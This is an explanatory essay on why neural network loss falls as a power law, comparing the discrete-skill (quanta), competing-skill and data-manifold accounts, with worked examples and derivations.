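# Why neural network loss falls as a power law: discrete skills, data manifolds or memorized long tails

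## What is a neural scaling law, and why does a power law need explaining?

A neural scaling law is an empirical finding about how a neural network's error shrinks as the network, its training data or its training time grows. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps, each of which slightly improves the network's predictions on a batch of examples. In language, images and several other domains, researchers have found that the error falls along the same kind of curve, a power law, over many orders of magnitude. A laboratory can therefore train a few small models and forecast how well a large one will do before paying to train it.

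Researchers have not settled why the curve has this shape. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) group scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's laws as simple empirical regularities in coarse quantities, and list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

### Loss, excess loss and the straight line

The error here is the loss. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The test loss is the average over a large body of text that the model did not train on.

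Part of this loss never goes away. If a sentence reports the result of a coin toss, the best possible prediction is one half for heads and one half for tails, which costs 0.69 nats however large the model is. Natural text is full of milder cases, such as which name a novelist picks for a minor character. Excess loss is the test loss minus this floor. Some papers, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) among them, use the name "reducible loss" for the same quantity. A scaling law in the number of parameters $N$ then has the form

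$$L(N) = L_\infty + A\,N^{-\alpha_N}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha_N$ is the scaling exponent. The same form serves for the number of training examples $D$, with exponent $\alpha_D$, and for the number of training steps $S$, with exponent $\alpha_S$.

Moving the floor to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log A - \alpha_N \log N$$

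which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha_N$. That is why these curves look straight on log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies a quantity by the same factor. Ten times more parameters always removes the same fraction of the excess loss, whether the network goes from a million parameters to ten million or from a billion to ten billion.

Ignoring the floor makes the exponent look smaller than it is. Suppose a made-up task has a floor of 2 nats and an exponent of 0.3, and a small network has a loss of 3 nats. Networks ten and a hundred times larger will have losses of about 2.50 and 2.25. Fitting the raw loss would give an exponent of 0.08 between the first two networks and 0.05 between the last two. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that in practice this mistake can easily make an exponent less than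 half its true value. They also tested whether a power law is the right curve by fitting an exponential decay to the same measurements, which came from small language models and simpler synthetic tasks. For loss against data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times lower in every case. For loss against parameters, it was 5 to 100 times lower, with one exception.

### Kaplan's measurements and what has changed since

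In the study that made scaling laws famous, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on text from web pages. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters ($N$), and the datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens ($D$). The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. With plenty of data, test loss fell as $N^{-0.076}$. With a large model and limited data, it fell as $D^{-0.095}$. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

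Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training as a sum of two terms, one that depends on model size and one that shrinks with the number of training steps $S$ as $S^{-0.76}$. The exponent of 0.76 therefore describes only how quickly a given model approaches its final loss, so it is not directly comparable with the other two exponents.

These fits had no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that one must exist, since natural language has some real unpredictability, but they saw no sign of the curves levelling off and left it out. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and did include one. Their formula, which most people know by the name of their model, Chinchilla, is

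$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where they read $E$ as the entropy of natural text, meaning the loss of an ideal predictor.

Hoffmann and colleagues also overturned the 2020 paper's best-known practical advice. Kaplan's fits implied that ten times more computing power should be used to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, so by a bit over three times each. They attributed the difference partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to Kaplan's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each training step is), which made short training runs look worse than necessary. Barkeshli and colleagues could also reproduce the gap by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters.

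The Chinchilla formula also has problems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced errors in its published constants to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement that combines Kaplan's form with Chinchilla's. On one full grid of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's, although the two errors were nearly equal on the farthest extrapolations.

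So the exact numbers from 2020 have been superseded, as has the idea that one formula with fixed constants covers every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes. The basic observation has held up much better. Over wide ranges, excess loss is close to a straight line on log-log axes, and in language modelling the line is shallow.

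### Why the shape is odd

A learner that has to add numbers gets most long sums wrong until it finds the rule for carrying digits, and then it gets all of them right. Its loss should stay flat, drop sharply to its minimum, and remain there because nothing is left to learn. If a neural network learned language by finding one or a few general rules, its loss curve should look similar.

Under a power law, progress never stops but requires ever more resources, because each halving of the excess loss means multiplying the resources already used by the same factor. If the excess loss fell exponentially, each halving would require only the same additional amount.

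Ordinary statistics produces power laws too. Barkeshli and colleagues show that if you estimate a fixed table of probabilities, such as how often each word follows each other word, by counting in the training data, the excess loss falls as $1/D$. That is an exponent of 1, so ten times more data removes nine tenths of the excess loss. With Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095, ten times more data removes only about a fifth of the loss. A theory of neural scaling therefore has to explain why the curve is so shallow and also stays straight over such a long range.

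One natural reply is that language involves many rules, and the sum of many sudden improvements could look smooth. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility when they warned that smooth gains in loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in what a model can do. One of the three explanations below builds on this idea, though whether individual abilities really arrive suddenly is a separate empirical question.

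### What a small exponent costs

Halving the excess loss requires increasing a resource by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha}$, so small differences in the exponent $\alpha$ have large effects. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured an exponent of 0.083 for the mean loss of Pythia, a family of openly available language models of increasing size. The measurement used the six smallest models and excluded the seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, which fell off the trend. If excess loss falls with that exponent, halving it takes about 4,200 times more parameters.

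| Exponent | Origin | Excess loss left after one doubling | Growth needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | Kaplan and colleagues, parameters | 95% | about 9,100 times |
| 0.083 | Michaud and colleagues, parameters | 94% | about 4,200 times |
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues, data | 94% | about 1,500 times |
| 0.3 | the made-up task with a floor of 2 nats | 81% | about 10 times |
| 1 | counting into a fixed table | 50% | 2 times |

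Each halving of the excess loss multiplies the number of parameters needed by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.083, a network with a million parameters would need 4.2 billion to halve its excess loss and roughly 18 trillion to cut it to a quarter. This is what Kaplan and colleagues meant by diminishing returns.

The increase in scale needed to halve the loss above the floor depends heavily on where the floor is set, though. Kaplan's exponents effectively assume a floor of zero, and an exponent fitted to the loss above a realistic floor will usually be larger. A halving takes thousands of times more scale at an exponent of 0.083 but only about ten times more at 0.3, so a theory's predicted exponent needs to be compared with one fitted using a realistic floor. Scaling can be worthwhile even when the exponent is small, since a loss reduction of a few percent can accompany a large change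 in what a model can do.

### Long tails, surfaces and short procedures

The explanations on offer rest on two ideas about data, both familiar from everyday life.

Word counts in any large body of text show the long tail. The most common English word, "the", appears about twice as often as the second most common word and about three times as often as the third. This is a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the $k$-th most common item is proportional to a negative power of $k$. For words, that power is close to $-1$. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this rule exactly, the 1,000 most common words would make up about two thirds of all text, and most of the other 49,000 would appear very rarely. Similarly, a family doctor sees colds every day and some diseases once in a career. Someone who learns from such a stream masters the common cases quickly and then spends almost all further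 effort on rare ones.

The other idea is the data manifold, a low-dimensional surface on or near which the real data lie. Imagine photographs of one wall clock, all taken from the same spot in the same light. If each photograph has a million brightness values, it is a point in a space of a million dimensions. But only the time varies between photographs, and as it changes the points trace out a single closed loop. This loop is the data manifold, and its intrinsic dimension $d$ is 1 because there is only one independent direction in which to move along it. If the photographer can also move left or right, up or down, and closer or farther away, the intrinsic dimension rises to 4.

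Intrinsic dimension determines how many extra points it takes to sample the data more finely. Halving the spacing between sample points takes twice as many points along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues pointed to older statistical models in which a power-law exponent is, very roughly, the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

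Both ideas depend on what kind of task the network faces. Some tasks have a compact algorithm, a procedure whose description is short compared with the number of cases it handles and need not get longer as it covers more. The rules of addition, for example, fit on a single page and work for numbers of any length. There is no such procedure for the birthdays of everyone in a city, because each new resident adds an entry and no rule makes the list shorter. If some residents come up in conversation daily and most almost never, learning the birthdays is an irreducibly long-tailed task, and a learner will keep improving slowly as long as it keeps meeting new people. Many real tasks are a mixture. English past tenses have a short rule (add "-ed") and a list of exceptions such as "went" and "brought".

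We can't tell from a shallow loss curve alone what kind of task produced it. Predicting language may be mostly a matter of memorizing arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, in which case no short program could do much better than a large network. Or a much shorter procedure may exist for a good part of the task, and networks may approach it slowly because of how they learn.

### Three explanations

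Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. If the use frequencies of the quanta (the share of examples on which each one helps prediction) follow a Zipf distribution, and the network learns the most useful quanta first, then many small drops in loss add up to a smooth power law.

On the manifold account, the network fits a smooth function over a data manifold, and more parameters or examples let it capture finer detail. The excess loss then falls as a power law whose exponent shrinks as the manifold's intrinsic dimension grows, so a shallow curve suggests that the data vary in many independent directions.

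The memorization account assumes a learner that answers correctly on items it has already seen and on no others. It does not require skills or a smooth function. If the items follow a Zipf distribution, the probability that the next one is new falls as a power of the number of examples so far, and so does the loss.

All three accounts concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict raw data such as text. Developers now add further stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains in capability increasingly come from such later techniques, though more computing power for pretraining still helps. The exponents above and the three explanations were not meant to cover how performance scales with reinforcement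 learning, which follows different curves.

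## How could learning a list of discrete skills produce a smooth power law?

Predicting text takes many separate abilities. To continue "2534 + 7261 =" a model has to add, and to continue a conversation between two physicists it has to know some physics. Michaud and colleagues, who give both examples, treat such abilities as made up of quanta, which are basic skills such as retrieving a fact or running an algorithm. The name alludes to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks.

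Their account rests on three hypotheses:

- Many prediction problems break down into discrete quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. A well-trained network learns them in that order, so more parameters, data or training just take it further down the list.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

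Networks improve suddenly because quanta are discrete. Since quanta are learned in a fixed order, the number $n$ learned so far is enough to describe a network. The loss follows a power law only because the frequencies with which quanta are used also follow one. If each quantum were instead used half as often as the one before it, learning each new quantum would halve the excess loss, and the loss would fall exponentially with $n$.

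### From use frequencies to a loss curve

Write $p_k$ for the use frequency of the $k$-th quantum. Michaud and colleagues assume

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, so that the frequencies add up to 1. They also assume that every example is monogenic, meaning that its prediction depends on at most one quantum. On the examples that use a quantum, the average loss is $b$ before the network learns it and $a$ afterwards, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum.

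A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of

$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

The floor is $a$, and the excess loss is $(b-a)$ times the share of examples that need a quantum the network lacks. For all but the smallest $n$, an integral is a good approximation to the remaining sum:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

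This gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent drops from $\alpha+1$ to $\alpha$ because the loss is the sum of all the entries in the tail of the list, and that sum shrinks more slowly than the entries themselves.

The same formulas imply that the jumps become too small to notice. Learning the $n$-th quantum lowers the loss by $(b-a)p_n$, which is a fraction of about $\alpha/n$ of the excess loss. If $\alpha$ is below 1, each jump from the thousandth quantum onward removes at most a thousandth of the remaining excess loss.

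The loss on a quantum before the network learns it, $b$, may not be constant. A model that knows only how common each token is will give rare tokens a low probability, so $b$ should arguably be higher for rare quanta. Michaud and colleagues tested this case by setting $b_k = -\log p_k$ and the loss after learning, $a_k$, to 0. The excess loss then has an extra term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\log n$, so the line on log-log axes bends slightly and straightens only for large $n$. If learning a quantum instead multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor for every quantum, the excess loss follows the plain power law.

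The monogenic assumption is harder to defend for language. Most tokens that Michaud and colleagues inspected improved at several model sizes, which would make them polygenic if the hypothesis is true. The derivation still works if the contributions of different quanta add up, but then the average loss reduction from each quantum has to follow a power law. A power law in how often each quantum helps is no longer enough.

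### From quanta to parameters, examples and steps

Researchers measure loss against parameters, data and steps, so the theory needs a rule that converts each resource into a number of quanta.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A network with $N$ parameters then has room for about $N/C$ quanta, and the excess loss falls as $(N/C)^{-\alpha}$, so the scaling exponent for parameters, $\alpha_N$, equals $\alpha$.

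For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number $\tau$ of examples that use it. A set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ examples of quantum $k$, so the last quantum the network learns is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, this gives $n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. So $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller than $\alpha_N$. Rare quanta need more data but no more parameters. (A threshold well above 1 also makes the curve less noisy than in an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, in which a single occurrence is enough.)

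That argument applies when the network goes through the training set many times. When it sees each example only once, the number of training steps may limit what it learns. If the number of steps needed to learn quantum $k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$, the same algebra gives $\alpha_S = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, each quantum needs 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, and learning it lowers the loss by 1 nat on the examples that use it.

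| Quanta learned | Parameters needed | Frequency of the last quantum learned | Examples needed | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25,000 | 1 in 330 | 33,000 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 260,000 | 0.077 |
| 400 | 400,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1 million | 0.038 |
| 1,600 | 1.6 million | 1 in 167,000 | 17 million | 0.019 |

Each row has half the excess loss of the row above it. Halving the excess loss takes 4 times the parameters, an exponent of 1/2, and 8 times the examples, an exponent of 1/3. Learning the hundredth quantum lowers the loss by about 0.0004 nats, or half a percent of the excess.

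### A dataset built to fit the hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In sparse parity, a network sees a long string of random bits and has to report the parity of a few fixed positions, which it has to find by trial and error. A network that has found only some of the positions, say two of three, can do no better than guessing, because the remaining bit flips the answer half of the time.

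The multitask version combined 500 such problems. Each input had 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit was 1, and its position determined which subtask applied. Each subtask used its own randomly chosen set of 3 task bits, so learning a subtask meant finding the right set among 161,700 possible sets. The frequency of the $i$-th subtask was proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.4$. About a third of all inputs belonged to the most common subtask and about one in 17,000 to the rarest.

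They trained networks with a single hidden layer for 200,000 steps, in batches of 20,000 examples, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each parameter. To vary the number of parameters, they changed the width of the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units and kept supplying fresh data. To vary the amount of data, they gave a network wide enough not to run out of capacity a fixed training set of between 10,000 and 5 million examples, and recorded the point at which its mean test loss was lowest.

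Mean test loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, steps and examples, but the loss on any one subtask stayed on a plateau, then dropped to nearly zero within a narrow range of scale. Loss on common subtasks mostly dropped before loss on rare ones, and the average over all 500 was smooth. The curves for parameters were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

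Two of the three hypotheses hold in this dataset by construction, since the subtasks are all-or-nothing and the researchers chose their frequencies. The experiment could still have gone wrong in two ways: the networks might not have learned the subtasks in order of frequency, or the conversion rules might have failed. The order came out about right. The conversion rules did less well when Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment for several values of $\alpha$:

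- For steps, the measured exponent was consistently too high. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the theory predicts 0.29, and they measured about 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time than expected, with learning time growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$.
- For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. The number of subtasks that the networks eventually learned did grow as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect that stopping at the lowest mean loss cut training off before the networks had learned the rarer subtasks.
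- For parameters, the exponent was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. They suggest that width may also affect how well training works, as well as how much a network can hold.

The faster learning of rare subtasks only partly explains the exponent for steps. Putting $p_k^{-0.81}$ into the derivation raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to only about 0.35. The finite list may explain part of the remaining gap. The loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500 subtasks, so the curve has to become steeper than $n^{-\alpha}$ near the end.

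### Why a network might learn each skill suddenly

The derivations above assume that networks learn quanta one at a time and that learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives both assumptions from the training dynamics of a very simple model.

Their model has the right answer to every subtask built in, and only has to learn how strongly to use it. It stores the strength of skill $k$ as a product of two parameters, $a_kb_k$, in imitation of a network with two layers. Gradient descent changes $a_k$ at a rate proportional to $b_k$, and $b_k$ at a rate proportional to $a_k$. While both are close to zero, neither moves much. As they grow they speed each other up, until the skill nears full strength and there is no error left to drive further change. If full strength is 1 and $r_k(0)$ is the strength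 at the start, then after training time $t$ it is

$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta\,p_k t}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. Frequency and time enter it only as the product $p_kt$, so a skill that is ten times rarer goes through the same curve ten times more slowly. That is the assumption Michaud and colleagues needed for their exponent in steps, and the model reproduces all three of their exponents.

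It also gives an exponent for compute, which Nam and colleagues count as parameters times steps. Learning $n$ skills takes parameters in proportion to $n$ and steps in proportion to $n^{\alpha+1}$. Compute therefore grows as $n^{\alpha+2}$, and the excess loss falls as compute to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+2)$. In the worked case, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the exponent is $-0.2$, so halving the excess loss takes 32 times as much compute.

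A real network has to discover the skills first. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted one extra constant for each resource on a two-layer network learning a single parity task. They used these constants to predict when a network would learn each of five such tasks, and the predictions came close to the observed jumps. The fits implied that the network needed about 800 examples and 4 hidden units per skill, which correspond to the threshold $\tau$ and the capacity $C$. A transformer trained on the same kind of data also learned its five skills at times that grew as $k^{\alpha+1}$. However, both tests covered only five skills. The two-layer network also took longer than the model predicted to finish learning a skill, because it spread each one over several hidden units that learned at different speeds.

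Skills in the model also cannot interfere with one another, because every input belongs to exactly one skill and each skill has its own parameters. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) drops that restriction. In it, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network with a large number $P$ of hidden units, which represent the skills. Each teacher unit responds to one direction in the input space, and the weight of the $p$-th unit is proportional to $p^{-\beta}$. Several student units can move towards the same teacher unit, and all the student units affect one another through the shared loss.

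Their proof shows where the plateaus come from. In a space with many dimensions, a randomly initialized student unit points almost at right angles to every teacher direction. Let $u$ be the squared overlap between a student unit and its teacher unit, which is near 0 at the start and 1 when they line up. For one common choice of activation function, $u$ grows at a rate of about $8a\,u^2$ while it is small, where $a$ is the teacher unit's weight. The solution is

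$$u(t) = \frac{u(0)}{1 - t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{8a\,u(0)}$$

The squared overlap starts at 0.001 and reaches only 0.002 at half the critical time $T$ and 0.01 at $0.9T$, so nearly all of the progress comes right at the end. Once a student unit has matched a teacher unit, that part of the error disappears and no longer attracts the other student units. Ren and colleagues proved that the skills are therefore learned almost independently, even though nothing in the setup separates them.

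Matching the $p$-th teacher unit lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its squared weight, $p^{-2\beta}$, so $2\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha+1$ in the quanta model. The exponent for the student's width is $2\beta - 1 = \alpha$, as the quanta model also predicts. For training steps at a fixed learning rate, the exponent is $(2\beta-1)/\beta = 2\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, twice the quanta prediction. It is larger because learning time depends on a unit's weight while the loss depends on the weight squared, so weak skills take less extra time to learn than their small effect on the loss would suggest. If the learning rate may depend on the length of the run, the best exponent for the number of examples is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which matches the quanta model. Learning weaker skills then requires smaller steps, because noise from individual examples would otherwise obscure them.

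The proof applies only when the inputs are pure Gaussian noise and the teacher directions are all at right angles to one another and far fewer than the input dimensions. It shows that a network can keep unrelated skills separate without help, but it doesn't cover skills that overlap.

### Skills that compete: the Geometry and Domino models

Ren and colleagues analysed plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the gradient of the loss, whereas Michaud and colleagues trained their parity networks with Adam. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this difference strongly affects learning times. They trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were proportional to $1/p_k$, the rare task would have taken ten times as long. It took about twice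 as long, and it began to improve quickly only after the network had learned the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

Their Geometry model is meant to reproduce it as simply as possible. Each skill is a direction in parameter space, and the skill level $s_i$ measures how far training has moved the parameters in that direction. In the regression version, the loss is the sum over skills of $p_i(1-s_i)^2$. With SGD, a rare skill produces a small gradient and takes roughly $1/p_i$ time to learn. SignGD moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose between up and down. If one skill's gradient is much larger than another's, it determines nearly all of these signs. The parameters then move at full speed towards the common skill and hardly at all towards the rare one. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient vanishes and the parameters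 move at full speed towards the rare one. In simulations with two skills, the rare one took about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. Adam's results fell between those of SGD and SignGD.

The Domino model is the limiting case in which every skill is far more frequent than the next and no training effort is wasted. The network learns the skills one after another, each in the same time $t_0$. After $S$ steps it has learned $n = S/t_0$ skills, so the excess loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$. The number of skills a network has room for is also proportional to its number of parameters, as in the quanta model, so $\alpha_S = \alpha_N = \alpha$. (Liu and colleagues write $\alpha$ for what is $\alpha+1$ here.) In the worked case, going from 100 to 400 skills would take 4 times as many steps, compared with 8 times as many under the $1/p_k$ rule.

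| Model | Time to learn the $k$-th skill grows as | $\alpha_N$ | $\alpha_S$ | $\alpha_S$ if $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta model (Michaud and colleagues) and exact solution (Nam and colleagues) | $k^{\alpha+1}$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.29 |
| Teacher and student, fixed learning rate (Ren and colleagues) | $k^{(\alpha+1)/2}$ | $\alpha$ | $2\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ | 0.57 |
| Domino model (Liu and colleagues) | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | 0.40 |

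The 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured on multitask sparse parity doesn't match any of these. Liu and colleagues repeated that experiment with four settings of Adam and found that both exponents changed with the setting. For the settings that trained best, both tended to fall between $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ and $\alpha$. An exponent in training steps therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data, so we can't infer the distribution of skills directly from it.

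I don't expect the strict Domino picture to hold far down a real list, because it requires each skill to be much more common than the next. With frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, the 101st skill is only 1.4% rarer than the 100th. In the simulations of the Geometry model, the one-after-another pattern was clear only for steep distributions and the first few skills, and the learning curves were smoother elsewhere.

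The Geometry model also casts doubt on the idea that a network has either learned a quantum or not. When there are more skills than parameters, the skill directions can't all be at right angles, so improving one skill helps some others and harms the rest. In the simulations, performance on some skills rose and then fell, and on some it ended up worse than random guessing. With 1,000 skills whose frequencies were proportional to $1/k$, the loss of small networks fell with an exponent $\alpha_N$ of about 0.34. In the quanta model, that distribution has $\alpha = 0$, so the predicted exponent is zero. The loss still followed a power law, but not because the network mastered the first $n$ skills and ignored the rest.

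### Skills that build on other skills

All the derivations above assume that a network can learn any skill at any time. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might be more realistic.

Liu and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to compute three parities on 32-bit strings: the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and of all four together. Parities of more bits are much harder to learn from scratch, but the third answer is the parity of the first two. The network began to learn the third task right after it had mastered the other two. The third task might have come last just because it had the weakest gradient, so Liu and colleagues ran a control in which it was the parity of four unrelated bits. The network learned this version much later, so in the first experiment it had evidently reused at least part of what it had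 learned for the easier tasks.

Dependencies between skills complicate the idea of a natural learning order based on frequency. A prerequisite is used at least as often as any skill that builds on it, if we count every example that relies on it, but a network is rewarded for learning it only if it lowers the loss by itself. Knowing the parity of bits 1 and 2 doesn't help predict the parity of all four bits, so a network trained only on the four-bit task would get no reward for learning this half of it. The prerequisite has to be useful elsewhere in the data, and when the network learns the harder skill then depends on how common those other uses are.

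Liu and colleagues simulated larger cases with what they call the Resource model, in which skills share a fixed pool of learning capacity in proportion to their gradients. They added a factor that holds a skill back until the network has learned its prerequisites. In one simulated chain, the most common skill depended on a rarer one, which depended on the rarest of the three. The simulated network learned the rarest first and the most common last, the reverse of the order that the quanta model assumes. Learning the last skill in such a chain removes more loss than learning the ones before it, so the argument that each new quantum removes a steadily smaller fraction of the excess no longer applies. A long list could still give a smooth curve if it contained many short chains that finished at different times, but showing this would need a separate derivation.

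## How could fitting a smooth function on a data manifold produce a power law?

In the manifold account, the network learns one smooth function rather than the quanta model's list of skills, so the loss should fall gradually on all examples instead of dropping suddenly on a few. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived a scaling exponent from this idea in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, using little more than the textbook theory of approximating curves by simple pieces.

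### Straight pieces on a curved surface

Suppose the wall clock in the earlier photographs has only an hour hand, and a network has to report how high the tip of the hand is above the centre of the dial. This height changes smoothly around the loop of photographs. If the network approximates it with 12 straight segments, one per hour, its largest error is about 3.3% of the hand's length. With 24 segments, the largest error is about 0.8%. Halving the width of the segments divides the error by 4 and the squared error by 16.

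The same thing happens with any smooth function. Near a point $x_0$,

$$f(x_0+h) = f(x_0) + f'(x_0)\,h + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(x_0)\,h^2 + \dots$$

A straight piece can match the first two terms, the value and the slope. The remainder grows as $h^2$, so a piece of width $s$ has an error proportional to $s^2$ and a squared error proportional to $s^4$.

On a surface with $d$ dimensions, it takes $N = s^{-d}$ cells of width $s$ to cover a region of width 1. Each cell therefore has width $s = N^{-1/d}$, and

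$$L \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}, \qquad \alpha_N = \frac{4}{d}$$

An intrinsic dimension of 4 gives an exponent of 1, a dimension of 17 gives 0.24, and a dimension of 53 gives 0.076.

This calculation still has to be extended to neural networks and to the loss that language models use. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so they compute functions made of flat pieces, as the derivation requires. Such a network may have far more pieces than parameters, but it can't adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take the number of parameters as the effective number of cells. The excess loss of a model that predicts probabilities, such as a language model, is proportional to the square of its error when the error is small, so it also falls as $s^4$. Sharma and Kaplan call their theory conjectural because the argument doesn't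 guarantee that training will find a good set of pieces.

The manifold account explains why the line on log-log axes can stay straight over such a wide range of parameter counts. On a manifold of dimension $d = 53$, multiplying the number of parameters by 100,000 makes each cell only about 20% narrower. Almost any smooth relation between cell width and loss will look like a power law over such a small change in width.

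### What the smoothness assumption does

The 4 in the exponent $4/d$ depends on how smooth the function is. If the function is only Lipschitz, meaning its output changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, then a constant value in each cell has an error proportional to $s$, and the squared error falls as $N^{-2/d}$. Getting $4/d$ also requires bounded second derivatives. The exponent changes with the loss function too. If the loss is the error raised to the power $p$, the exponent should be $2p/d$, and Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this for several values of $p$ in networks with $d$ of about 7.

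For sufficiently smooth functions, $4/d$ is the smallest exponent that a network making good use of its parameters should have. A generic function, one that bends in an unrelated way in every region of the surface, will come close to this minimum. A function with a simpler structure can do much better. In the extreme case, a straight-line function needs only one piece, whatever the dimension. (Some simple functions still produce power laws, which matters for the question of compact algorithms.)

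Sharma and Kaplan tested an intermediate case, a target that was the sum of two separate functions, each with its own three inputs. A network can learn the two parts in separate groups of units and add the results at the end, so the number of parameters it needs should depend on the dimension of the larger part, not the total. The measured dimension of the whole was 5.5, but the loss fell as fast as the rule predicts for a dimension of 2.5. With three such parts, the figures were 7.3 and 2.7. With one three-input part and one six-input part, they were 7.9 and 5.8.

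### How to measure the dimension of data

Inferring $d$ from the exponent would make the theory untestable, so Sharma and Kaplan measured it separately, using distances between data points. They represented each point by its activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network, usually for about 12,000 inputs. They chose activations over raw inputs because they define the data manifold by the task as well as by the data. A classifier, for example, can ignore any variation that doesn't affect the label.

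For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest neighbour. Call this ratio $\mu$. If the points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, the share of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is

$$C(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

and the density of the points cancels out. On a line, half of the points have a ratio above 2. On a flat surface the median ratio is 1.41, and in ten dimensions it is 1.07, because in a space with many dimensions there is much more room slightly farther out.

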